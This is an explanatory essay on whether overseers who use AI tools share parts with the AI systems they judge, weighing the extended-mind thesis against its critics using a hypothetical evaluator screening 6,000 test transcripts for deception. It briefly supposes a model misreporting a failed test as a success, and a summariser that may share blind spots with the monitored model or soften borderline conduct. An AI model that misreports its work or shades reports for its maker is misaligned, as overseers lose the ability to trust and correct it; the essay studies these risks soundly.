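# Whether AI-assisted overseers become part of the systems they oversee

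## Human oversight and the idea that thinking can include tools

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person or body (the overseer) has the task of judging an AI system (the overseen system) and the power to act on that judgment. Ethical guidelines and laws call for human oversight, usually as a safeguard against harms that technical measures fail to prevent. In AI-assisted oversight, the overseer uses AI tools to gather, read or weigh the evidence.

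In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argued that the things a person thinks with, such as a notebook, can literally be part of that person's mind. If the same is true of AI tools, an overseer who reasons with an AI system may come to include part of the system under review. It would then be unclear in what sense the overseer is separate from that system.

### What human oversight requires

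In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to work out a common account of human oversight. The resulting paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity aimed at sufficiently reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, catching an error by luck doesn't count, and an organisation has to give someone the role and train them for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms rarer and less severe.

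Gaube and colleagues distinguish two layers. The task layer holds the job, the AI system that does it, any people who work with the system, and the organisation around them. The oversight layer holds the oversight task, the oversight personnel, their organisation and, optionally, oversight technology. In their hospital example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and separate software flags possible mistakes for the radiologist. That software belongs to the oversight layer, but as technology rather than personnel. An organisation that fills in their template lists the ways its oversight technology might fail, much as it does for the AI system itself. This separation between overseers and their tools is the ordinary view, which the extended-mind thesis puts in doubt.

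A definition does not settle when oversight works. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the same goal of reducing risk and work back to what a person would need in order to achieve it. In their account an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button gives this power. A broken one, or an office that ignores the overseer's objections by default, offers only what they call "pseudo-options".
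- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which risks are present and which action would reduce them. Some ignorance is tolerable.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep removes this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's attention wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risks and gives other interests their proper weight. A racist in charge of a university admission system could have the other three and use them to make the outcomes worse.

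Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions as the conditions of moral responsibility, so for them an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different levels of knowledge and control. Their definition of epistemic access requires the overseer to have knowledge, but it also leaves open whether information the overseer could call up from a tool already counts.

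Better information is also not enough by itself. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. These self-reports are better evidence about people's sense of responsibility than about their ability to catch errors. Still, they suggest a tool that informs overseers but narrows their options could weaken the sense of understanding it was meant to support.

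The European Union has turned similar demands into law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as consolidated to 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk is a legal category that includes, for example, systems for remote biometric identification. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. These provisions correspond fairly closely to epistemic access and causal power. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules begin to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

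Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Sterz and colleagues explain that people with this bias use the automated output instead of searching for information themselves. Good systems make this bias worse, because it is reasonable to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system has been right for months. Psychologists call the resulting habit "learned carelessness".

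The warning covers only the output of the high-risk system under oversight. Where Article 14 mentions the overseer's own aids, such as interface tools and methods of interpretation, it treats them as help. An overseer could therefore follow the warning as worded by being properly suspicious of the overseen system, but still make the mistake it is meant to prevent by accepting without question whatever a second AI tool reported about that system.

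People also expect an overseer to be independent, because a check is useful when its result can differ from the system's. If the overseer merely repeats the system's verdict, the second verdict adds no evidence, even if it is sincere. Sterz and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In a conflict of roles, a personnel manager who must both find the best candidates and correct the hiring system's unfairness may put the first duty ahead of the second. In anchoring, a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to rate the defendant as high-risk, partly because the score draws attention to information that agrees with it. One remedy they discuss is to withhold the system's output until the person has formed their own view.

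According to the European Commission's *Article 70* page, the AI Act requires the national authorities that apply it to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", to protect the objectivity of their work. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except where the law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. Independence can mean several things, from an official's freedom from pressure to a judgment's freedom from someone else's errors, but all these provisions assume that the overseer is separate from the system being overseen.

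### An evaluator and her summariser

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to release a new language model, and an evaluator at an outside testing body has to judge whether the model deceives people when deception would help it complete a task. The company runs the model through 6,000 simulated jobs, each of which produces a transcript of the instructions and the model's replies and actions. At ten minutes per transcript, the evaluator would need 1,000 hours to read them all, or about half a year of full-time work.

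So the evaluator uses a second language model, the summariser, to write a paragraph about every transcript, score each one for signs of deception and rank them. She reads the top 60 transcripts in full, skims a few hundred of the summaries and recommends for or against release. The company has agreed to follow her recommendation.

This stretches the definitions a little, since Gaube and colleagues and Article 14 mainly address systems already in use. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws the boundary more widely, saying that oversight can take place when people design a system, while it runs, or when they inspect it, although the paper studies only oversight of running systems. The argument relies on the evaluator monitoring the model's behaviour and having the authority to stop its release.

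Her reason for using a tool is also realistic. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check the grades on two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate their effort, for instance by learning where the AI was weak or by looking at borderline cases. The workshops show that reading everything becomes impractical well before 6,000 transcripts, but they were small and meant to improve interface design, so they do not show how often such overseers miss errors.

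Sterz and colleagues say this kind of help can make oversight more effective. Their example is a tool that sets aside the job applicants whom a hiring system has obviously treated fairly, so that the human overseer has fewer cases to review. The tool improves the overseer's epistemic access, and the summariser does the same for the evaluator. She also keeps her causal power, since the decision about release still depends on her.

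But she now learns about the transcripts almost entirely through the summariser. Suppose that in one transcript the model reports a failed test as a success, and the summariser describes the run as routine. The transcript ranks 3,000th, and the evaluator never opens it. By reading the top 60 carefully, she can find false alarms, where the summariser wrongly flagged deception, but to find missed cases like this one she would have to look among the other 5,940. She also sees each transcript's score before she reads it, so anchoring may affect her as it affects the judge.

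It also matters where the summariser comes from. It could be another developer's model, an earlier version of the model under test, or a second copy of that model. Under the extended-mind thesis, any of these might be part of the evaluator, but only the second copy would be the same model she is judging. An earlier version might share much of its training with the model under test, and another developer's model might share as little as some training data.

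### Otto, Inga and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers begin with a simpler example, the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. They cite measurements by the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to choose the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to position it. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make thinking easier.

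Clark and Chalmers also consider a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They expect most people to agree that the implant's rotations are part of the player's thinking. Yet the button and the implant perform the same computation. The obvious remaining difference is that the implant is inside the skull, and appealing to that would assume that thinking must happen there, which is the point in dispute. From such cases they draw what philosophers now call the parity principle, that an outside process counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive in the head. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark calls the principle a rule of thumb and adds that the outside part belongs to the process "for that time". A tool can therefore be part of someone's thinking during a task and stop being part of it afterwards.

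The parity principle can be applied to the evaluator in the same way. Suppose her own memory could sort through 6,000 transcripts overnight and give her the gist in the morning. If we would count that sorting as part of her thinking without hesitation, then the principle also counts the same sorting done on a server. But someone might hesitate over a memory that did so much on its own, and in that case the principle wouldn't apply.

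Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from processes to beliefs with a story about two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto likewise had the belief before he opened the notebook. They think information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding action, and the notebook entry plays the same role for Otto as the memory does for Inga.

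One could object that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed the belief about 53rd Street when he read it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and replies that one could also say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. Nobody describes her that way, because the extra step explains nothing. Otto is so used to his notebook that he consults it without first forming beliefs about it. Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook has the museum on 51st Street. They conclude that he believes it is on 51st Street, so two people with the same brain states can differ in what they believe.

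Not every handy source of information qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case: the notebook is a constant in his life, he can easily get at its contents, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and he consciously endorsed each entry at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. They call the status of the fourth feature "arguable", since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, without ever endorsing them.

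Clark later gives three conditions, known as the trust-and-glue conditions, for including an outside resource in a person's cognitive system, and no longer requires past endorsement. First, the resource must be reliably available and typically in use. Second, the person must more or less automatically endorse the information it provides, usually without scrutinizing it critically, and trust it about as much as a clear memory. Third, the information must be easily accessible when the person needs it. Otto's notebook meets these conditions. A book in a home library does not, and neither does Google on a mobile phone, because people do not automatically endorse what they find there. Other people usually don't meet them either, though Clark and Chalmers allow that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might serve as the other's memory.

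The evaluator's summariser easily meets two of the three conditions. It is open on her screen all day, and a summary takes seconds to find. Whether it meets the third, automatic endorsement, depends on her habits. In her first week she may compare every tenth summary with its transcript, so the summariser does not meet the condition. After six months without a serious error, she may read the summaries without checking them. The summariser then meets the condition, but at about the same point a psychologist would start to describe her behaviour as learned carelessness.

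If past endorsement is a real requirement, the result is different. Otto wrote his own entries, but the evaluator has never seen most of the summaries, so she can't have approved them. An unread summary therefore could not yet be one of her beliefs, though the summariser's work could still be part of her reasoning process.

Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, has since tried to state the thesis more exactly. He starts with Clark's example of Diva, who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it through an external silicon circuit connected directly to her brain. Even prominent critics of the extended mind accept that the circuit would be part of her thinking, so the disputed claim must be stronger. Chalmers takes it to be that things outside a subject can partly constitute the subject's cognitive processes and mental states in virtue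 of the subject's interacting with them through perception and action. Otto interacts with his notebook in this way when he sees it and writes in it. The evaluator also reads a screen and types, so her case is disputed too, and a critic can object that the mind ends at perception and action.

### Four descriptions of the same desk

The literature contains several views that are easy to run together, because they all stress how much people depend on their surroundings when they think. They describe the evaluator and her summariser differently:

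- Extended cognition is the thesis that cognitive processes can have parts outside the body. On this view, the summariser's sorting of the transcripts can be a stage in the evaluator's own reasoning.
- The extended-mind thesis is stronger: things outside the body can partly make up mental states such as beliefs. A stored summary of transcript 4,112 might then be something the evaluator already believes, provided that it plays the right role and that past endorsement is not required.
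- Embedded cognition is the rival thesis that thinking depends heavily on tools which remain outside it. The evaluator could not do her job without the summariser, but her reasoning starts when she reads what is on the screen.
- Distributed cognition is the study of cognitive work as done by a group of people and artifacts together. Here one would study the whole testing team, with its evaluators, software, checklists and meetings, and ask how the group arrives at a verdict.

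It would be hard to tell extended from embedded cognition by watching the evaluator work. On both views, she will be slower without the summariser, and its omissions will carry over into her recommendation. The views differ on whether the summariser is part of the reasoner or a tool the reasoner uses. Distributed cognition does not require an answer, since its unit of study is larger than any one person. Clark and Chalmers cite a well-known example of such research, Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), as related work on the cognitive properties of groups. When Gaube and colleagues call oversight "distributed", however, they mean that an organisation divides the duties among several people, such as an operator, a domain expert and a compliance officer, which does not depend on any view about where a mind ends.

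## The case that an AI-assisted overseer contains part of what it oversees

The overlap argument begins with the extended-mind thesis and concludes that an AI-assisted overseer is not independent of the system under review. It has six steps:

1. A resource that meets the trust-and-glue conditions is part of its user's cognitive system.
2. The overseer's AI tool meets these conditions.
3. The tool is the overseen system, or is part of it.
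4. So the overseer and the overseen system share a part.
5. Independent oversight requires that the overseer and the overseen system share no part.
6. So the oversight is not independent.

This argument is reconstructed from claims that different authors make for different purposes, and none of them defends all six steps. Clark and Chalmers supply step 1. Later writers on AI tools mostly defend steps 1 and 2. They tend to leave step 3 unstated because they write about AI in general and do not say whether the AI helping a person is also the AI that person is judging.

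Steps 4 and 6 follow from the others, so a critic has to reject step 1, 2, 3 or 5. Defenders of embedded cognition reject step 1. Step 2 is doubtful for an overseer who keeps checking her tool. Whether step 3 is true depends on which AI the tool is and what counts as one system. Step 5 rests on the assumption that independence requires having no shared parts, when it might instead require having no shared errors.

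Step 6 is the claim that independence is absent. The argument could also support a weaker conclusion, that a shared part reduces independence, perhaps only a little. The strongest conclusion it could support is that independent human oversight is a contradiction in terms, so nobody could provide it even in principle.

The six steps do not show incoherence, because steps 2 and 3 happen to be true of one overseer and one tool. The evaluator could switch off the summariser and read every transcript herself, or she could find a tool unrelated to the model under test. Showing incoherence would require showing that no possible overseer could do either.

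### How an AI tool could become part of its user

Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) gives the most general reason to accept step 1. Clark holds that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which fluidly take in non-biological resources. If so, overseers were already part of hybrid systems before they used AI. The evaluator already thinks with notes and checklists, and the summariser is one more addition. But this is a claim about people in general, so it cannot settle step 2 for any particular tool.

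*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes three criteria for when an AI system goes from modelling a person's thinking to being part of it: the person and the system adapt to each other, the system does the same job as the mental function it supports, and the two are causally coupled. A sceptic about a system that meets all three must either reject functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role, or name something testable that the system still lacks. By the paper's own standard, the theory fails if long-term studies do not bear out its five predictions. The criteria also differ from trust and glue, since a summariser that never changed in response to the evaluator would fail the first one, however much she trusted it.

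*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines a cognitive extender as an external physical or virtual element that improves a person's cognition through close coupling, and whose removal takes away all of that benefit, or more if the person's own skill has declined in the meantime. The paper writes A[E] for a person A extended by a tool E, and A + E for a person and a system that work together as two parties. The overlap argument depends on A[E], because in A + E the evaluator and her tool remain separate.

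Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation as an example. Someone who sends off a whole novel and gets it back in another language has outsourced the job. Someone who works with the translation system interactively, leaves it the easy passages and learns where it goes wrong is using it as an extender. By this standard the evaluator's case is mixed. She hands over 6,000 transcripts in one batch, which looks like outsourcing, but if she questioned and redirected the summariser all day, it would look more like extension. They also consider the tool's lack of autonomy crucial. A summariser that decided for itself which leads to follow might be more useful to the evaluator but less a part of her.

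Hernández-Orallo and Vold come closest to the overlap argument when they warn about responsibility. Where the law forbids an autonomous system E, or requires a person to supervise it, they expect companies to be tempted to use A[E], a person extended by E. The supervisor's tool would then be the supervised system, as in step 3. They ask who would be to blame for a mistake and advise against regulating only autonomous systems, because companies could use extended people to get around the rules. They do not conclude that supervision is impossible.

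An AI tool can also help form what a person means to say. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a speaker looking for a word to describe the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's prose. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it as the word she wanted. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call it midtension when a generative system's contributions become part of how someone intentionally produces a text or other work, and the person keeps some sense of authorship.

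Midtension requires the two contributions to interlock at the level of words or below. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo count the exchange of whole texts or paragraphs as conversation, which includes the evaluator's summaries. But suppose she writes her recommendation in an editor that completes her sentences. She types "The model shows", the editor offers "no pattern of deliberate deception", and she accepts this as what she was about to write. The AI has then helped produce the verdict as well as the evidence for it.

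Their work also casts doubt on the old idea that a tool has become part of its user when she no longer notices it. A smart tennis racket that adjusts a player's movements can feel perfectly natural to her while it steers her.

The broadest claims come from work on System 0, a proposed addition to the distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, analytical thinking (System 2). *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024) describes System 0 as a layer of AI processing that shapes the information reaching both. *System 0* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems meet key conditions for being part of a person's cognition, including reliability and trust, though they may also narrow thinking through flattery and amplified bias. The ranking of the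 transcripts fits the description of System 0 well. Before the evaluator has an opinion about any of them, the summariser has selected the 60 that she will read in full.

*Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) warns of "cognitive colonization", which it says occurs when an AI tool has become part of a person's thinking, outside parties have set the tool's goals, the person cannot see those goals, and she would reject the results on reflection. Suppose a developer trained the summariser to keep customers comfortable, so it describes borderline conduct mildly. The evaluator might mistake that mild description for her own impression of the runs. If the developer were also the company under review, its interests would be shaping the overseer's judgment from within.

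In an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), cited as evidence for this view, people did a simulated medical diagnosis task with a biased AI system and kept reproducing its bias after they stopped using it. Such lasting bias matters for oversight whatever the explanation, but it does not show that the system was part of their minds, because people also keep the errors they learn from a bad teacher. In Hernández-Orallo and Vold's terms, a bias that outlasts the tool looks more like something the person has internalized, which they contrast with extension. In *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger doubts that AI changes people so deeply and asks whether those who do not use ChatGPT are really fundamentally different.

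System 0 is still the most promising argument for the strongest conclusion, since an overseer can't simply set aside an influence that acts before she starts to deliberate. But if that influence reached everyone, independent oversight would be unattainable rather than incoherent, because we would still understand what it would be.

### Co-regulation instead of control

*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that people cannot make AI safe by constraining it as an external system, and that safety has to come from the design of the human–AI system as a whole. According to the paper, research on the control problem, the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions, assumes a separation between human thinking and AI that is becoming harder to defend. AI systems now influence what people attend to and which options they consider, and users adopt AI-generated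 preferences and patterns of reasoning as their own. A controller whose attention and aims the AI has shaped is not external to it. The paper therefore treats misalignment as a property of the human and the AI together.

They also worry about the move from search engines to language models. A search engine returns sources for the user to compare, whereas a language model gives one fluent answer. The user always has an explanation, so she feels she understands, but she may no longer be able to audit that explanation. An evaluator is in the same position when she reads a clear paragraph about a run and cannot easily see what it left out.

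In place of control they propose co-regulation, in which the human and the AI system constrain each other and do different work. People keep responsibility for goals, value judgments and interpretation in context, while the AI recognises patterns and quickly integrates large amounts of information. To keep the human role from weakening, the AI should justify its output, signal uncertainty, show where its information came from and prompt the user to verify when the stakes are high. For the evaluator, this might mean a summariser that quotes the lines behind each score and sends her to the full transcript when its confidence is low.

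They suggest two ways to measure how tightly a person and an AI system are coupled. One is the mutual information between their decisions over time, which measures how much one party's decisions reveal about the other's. The other is how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. Mutual information alone would mislead here, because if the evaluator and the summariser both classified all 6,000 transcripts correctly, their verdicts would match perfectly even if neither had seen the other's work.

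Gutoreva and colleagues also follow decision theory in distinguishing between relying on AI too much or too little overall and relying on it in the wrong cases. The evaluator makes the second mistake if 60 is a sensible number of transcripts to read but the top 60 are the wrong ones.

They answer the objection that co-regulation requires two parties with real goals and intentions, while a language model produces text by statistical processes. They reply that their claim is about how the interaction affects human thinking, so it does not depend on what the AI is like inside. They also answer the objection that people and AI systems are too unequal to coordinate, since they do not share goals or adapt at the same speed. They reply that people often coordinate well with each other even when they contribute unequally.

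The most important objection for oversight is that existing research already covers the problem. Automation researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed choosing a suitable level of automation and calibrating people's trust in it. Gutoreva and colleagues reply that these remedies assume a human supervisor can regain control. AI agents on long tasks may disrupt supervision before she can recover control, and a tool that changes how she thinks also changes the strategies she would use to supervise it.

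That reply is plausible, but it does not depend on the extended mind. A tool entirely outside the supervisor could weaken her skills in the same way. The reply therefore supports the mild conclusion that independence is reduced, but not step 1.

Gutoreva and colleagues admit that nobody has directly validated their framework. Researchers still need ways to measure its main concepts, and the continuous, two-way integration it assumes may occur only with sustained use or in certain tasks. They also acknowledge treating AI as a fairly unified category, although people probably couple differently with chatbots than with autonomous agents.

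They want co-regulation to preserve human oversight, which they do not call incoherent, and they include oversight mechanisms among the things designers should specify. It is also easier to picture the evaluator co-regulating with the summariser, which she uses every day, than with the model under test, which she must be free to reject. The summariser and the model under test may be different systems, which is easy to forget in a framework that treats "AI" as a single partner.

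### Four versions of the summariser

Whether they are different systems depends on which model the summariser is. A language model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. An instance is a single run of the model using those weights, with its own text to work on.

Suppose the model finishes a simulated job and then, in the same session, summarises what it did. The instance that writes the summary is the one under test, so step 3 is true. But the evaluator would be relying on 6,000 short-lived instances, each for only one job. It is hard to see how any of them could be as reliably available to her as Otto's notebook is to him, so step 2 is doubtful in the version that best fits step 3.

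In the second version, another instance with the same weights reads the finished transcripts. The two instances are of the same type, but this does not give them a part in common. If Otto and a stranger own copies of a guidebook that misprints the museum's address, they will both go to the wrong street, but this does not mean their minds overlap. Two instances of one model may likewise both miss the same kind of deception. Such shared errors are a serious problem for the evaluator, but they do not require a shared part.

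Two instances may also share hardware. Data centres often load one set of weights onto a group of chips and use it to answer many requests at once, so the same chips could run both the test and the summaries. The evaluator's extended mind and the model would then overlap in those chips. But moving the evaluator's requests to an identical machine would end the overlap without making her any better at catching deception.

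A different model from the same developer has its own weights. The developer may have trained both models on much of the same data, or made both from one earlier model, but neither gives the two models a part in common. The developer might also put one component, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs, around both models. If the filter counts as part of each system, the systems share a small part. A rival's model would normally share neither weights nor components with the model under test. In that case, step 3 is false, although similar training data may still give the two models some of the same blind spots.

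So the truth of step 3 varies with what "the overseen system" means:

| Meaning of "the overseen system" | Same running instance | Another instance, same weights | Another model, same developer | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One running instance | True | False | False | False |
| All running instances of the model | True | True | False | False |
| The developer's whole product | True | True if the product includes it | True if the product includes it | True if the product includes it |
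| AI in general | True | True | True | True |

The evaluator has to judge how the model behaves wherever it runs, so the most reasonable reading is that she oversees all its running instances. If she finds that it deceives people, she also has a reason to stop using her own copy. On this reading, a summariser with the same weights is part of what she oversees.

The developer's whole product matters when a company sells a model together with a monitoring dashboard that contains the summariser. Even then, Gaube and colleagues would put the dashboard in the oversight layer, separate from the AI system that does the job.

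Overseers judge particular AI systems, not AI in general, so an overseer who uses AI does not necessarily contain part of the system she oversees. If "system" is read as AI in general, the overlap argument seems to apply to everyone who uses AI to judge AI. Ganapini and colleagues encourage this reading when they describe System 0 as spread across all the AI systems that interact with a person.

Even where step 3 is true, the overlap may be small. Ganapini and colleagues limit System 0 to what the user can interact with. When someone searches on Google, her System 0 is the information she can reach in the time she has, which excludes most of what Google's algorithm could compute. By that limit, the evaluator includes the model's summaries but not its weights. The summaries are products of the model, and a product is not usually part of its producer, just as a letter is not part of its writer.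 A defender of the overlap argument has to claim that the computation behind the summaries is also part of the evaluator.

A further difficulty is that the summariser may not be part of the evaluator herself. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* distinguishes a narrow reading of the extended mind, on which outside things are parts of the agent, from a broader one, on which the agent and her surroundings together form a hybrid system. On the broader reading, the summariser is part of a system that includes the evaluator, but not part of her. Step 4 then follows only if the overseer is the hybrid system rather than the evaluator who signs the recommendation.

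### Whether the AI could extend into the overseer

Conversely, the overseer could be part of the AI's processing. Clark has described human cognition as centred on the organism, even when parts of it lie outside the organism. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges the assumption that a living thing must be at the centre, and proposes "human-extended machine cognition", in which people extend a machine. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition of an extender also allows for this. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* suggests that the idea could have a practical use, since a machine might gain from human abilities that complement its own.

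Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked in *ChatGPT, extended* whether an AI system can itself be extended, and tested the idea on Digital Andy, a system they had built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into passages and stored them in a database. When a user asks a question, an application finds the passages closest to it in meaning and sends them with the question to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The database resembles Otto's notebook because it holds information outside the model's weights. What the test shows about a model and a database applies equally to a model and a person.

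One doubt was whether the model needed the database. When Smart and colleagues told it to impersonate Clark but gave it no passages, it still answered some questions reasonably well. They do not think this rules out extension. If Inga chose to look up the museum's address in a notebook, she would be using the notebook just as Otto does, even though she could have remembered the address. On their view, extension depends on whether the retrieved information affects the answer, and they found signs that it did. Without the passages, for example, the model failed to connect the Dark Room Problem with predictive processing, the theory of the brain for which it is a puzzle. By the same reasoning, the summariser can be part of the evaluator's thinking when she uses it, even though she could read any transcript herself.

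They reached a negative verdict for a different reason. Unlike Otto, who decides to open his notebook, Digital Andy's model does not decide to search. The application takes the question, searches the database, calls the model and receives its answer, so one could just as well say that the model extends the application. In a footnote, they say that they disagree about how much this matters and that the view in the text is the lead author's.

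The same reasoning counts against the reverse claim in the evaluator's case, because she starts the summariser, chooses what to read and decides when to stop. But this conclusion depends on Digital Andy's design, and Smart and colleagues say the problem disappears with models that themselves determine when to search or call on another service. Such models are now common. A summariser of this kind might work through the 6,000 transcripts alone, send the evaluator the 40 it cannot classify and use her answers to continue, consulting her much as Otto consults his notebook.

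Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that a language model is not an autonomous agent, because it is not the product of its own activity, does not generate its own goals and is not fully the source of its interaction with the world. If only an autonomous agent can be at the centre of an extended mind, the summariser cannot be. Smart and colleagues do not need the summariser to be an autonomous agent, since they are willing to speak of extended computation and leave open whether the system has a mind.

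If the reverse claim is right about such cases, the overlap argument applies to far more than AI-assisted overseers. Some AI systems stop before a risky action, ask a person for approval and continue if she agrees. The system accepts her answer without checking it, as Otto accepts what he reads in his notebook. She would then be part of the system's process even if she decided without an AI tool, and by step 5 she would not be independent of it. Yet her power to refuse, which makes her part of the process, is also the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer.

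## The case that AI tools stay outside the overseer's mind

Step 1 of the overlap argument is the claim that a resource that meets the trust-and-glue conditions is part of its user's cognitive system. If this claim is false, the summariser stays outside the evaluator's mind however much she trusts it. Even if the summariser were a second copy of the model under test, the evaluator and that model would have no part in common.

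### Being connected to a mind and being part of it

*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by the philosophers Adams and Aizawa, opens with a joke about a pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician, meaning that the two closely affected each other. Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that a tool is part of a person's thinking because it is coupled to the person. But the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are not part of the muscle.

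Adams and Aizawa, in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, add the example of a thermostat. The metal strip inside it expands and contracts with the room's temperature, and it changes that temperature by switching the air conditioner on and off. But the expansion happens only in the strip. Similarly, the evaluator instructs the summariser, whose ranking changes what she reads next. A defender of embedded cognition can accept this two-way influence and still say that her thinking takes place in her head.

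One could reply that the evaluator and the summariser together make up a cognitive system. Adams and Aizawa are willing to grant this for the sake of argument, because not every part of a system does what the system does. An air-conditioning system contains a thermostat, but the electrical processes in the thermostat are not air-conditioning. A critic who makes the same concession could accept step 1 as worded and deny only that the summariser does any of the thinking. The critic would then have to block the argument at step 4 by saying that the overseer is the woman who signs the recommendation, not the larger system.

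Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replies with a joke of the same form about a monkey and a single neuron in its visual cortex. It would be absurd to say that the neuron thought there was a spiral because it was coupled to the monkey, but the neuron is still part of what the monkey thinks with. Clark says that coupling is supposed to make a pencil or a notebook part of a larger system that thinks, not to make the object itself think. The trust-and-glue conditions describe the sort of coupling that achieves this. Even if only some objects are suitable parts, something has to determine whose mind a suitable part belongs to, and Clark doubts that anything except coupling could.

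This answers the charge of a simple fallacy. Clark and Chalmers argue from the notebook's role in guiding Otto's actions, and coupling matters because it gives the notebook that role. Their argument rests on functionalism, as does Wheeler's (2010) defense of the extended view in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*. But a tool can play a large role in what someone does without being part of her, so step 1 still needs a reason to think that trust and easy access make it part of her. Clark also claims less than the overlap argument needs. He says that he and Chalmers described circumstances in which a mind would extend, but left open how often, if ever, people are in them.

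### Whether thinking requires non-derived content

Adams and Aizawa argue that a process is cognitive because of its own nature. They propose that cognitive processes involve non-derived content and follow causal principles that, as far as anyone has found, operate only in brains. They do not think cognition is limited to brains by definition. If surgeons could one day replace the eye's light-sensitive cells with synthetic cells that worked the same way, Adams and Aizawa would be willing to count those as part of a cognitive process. They even accept the parity principle, because they agree that being inside the head does not make something cognitive.

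A representation has derived content if its meaning depends on meanings that already exist. A stop sign means "stop" because people have agreed that it does. On this view, a thought about a tree gets its meaning from natural facts, without any such agreement. Otto's notebook and the stored summary of transcript 4,112 don't meet the requirement for underived content because both are written in English words.

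Clark objected that people also think with conventional symbols in their heads. Someone might solve a logic problem by imagining two overlapping circles, with the overlap standing for whatever belongs to both groups. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention fixes the meaning of circles on paper, while the mental image gets its meaning in some other way. The image does depend on someone having invented the diagrams, but thoughts about cars likewise depend on someone having invented cars, and those thoughts do not get their meaning by convention.

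Clark finds another example more telling. He imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of text they have seen, which they can later call up and read. The pictures show conventional writing, but he expects us to count them as part of the Martians' memory even before the Martians recall them. He adds that a whole can need a property that its parts lack. For example, a moral agent must be able to reason about the good of others, but not every part of the agent must. When Otto reads his notebook, the whole process includes many brain states with non-derived content.

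It would be strange to describe the Martians' own memory as merely a library they carry in their heads, though Adams and Aizawa could insist on it. Other defenders of the extended mind question whether outside symbols always have derived content. *Extended mathematical cognition* makes this case for mathematical notation, drawing on Richard Menary's theory of how people integrate such tools into their thinking.

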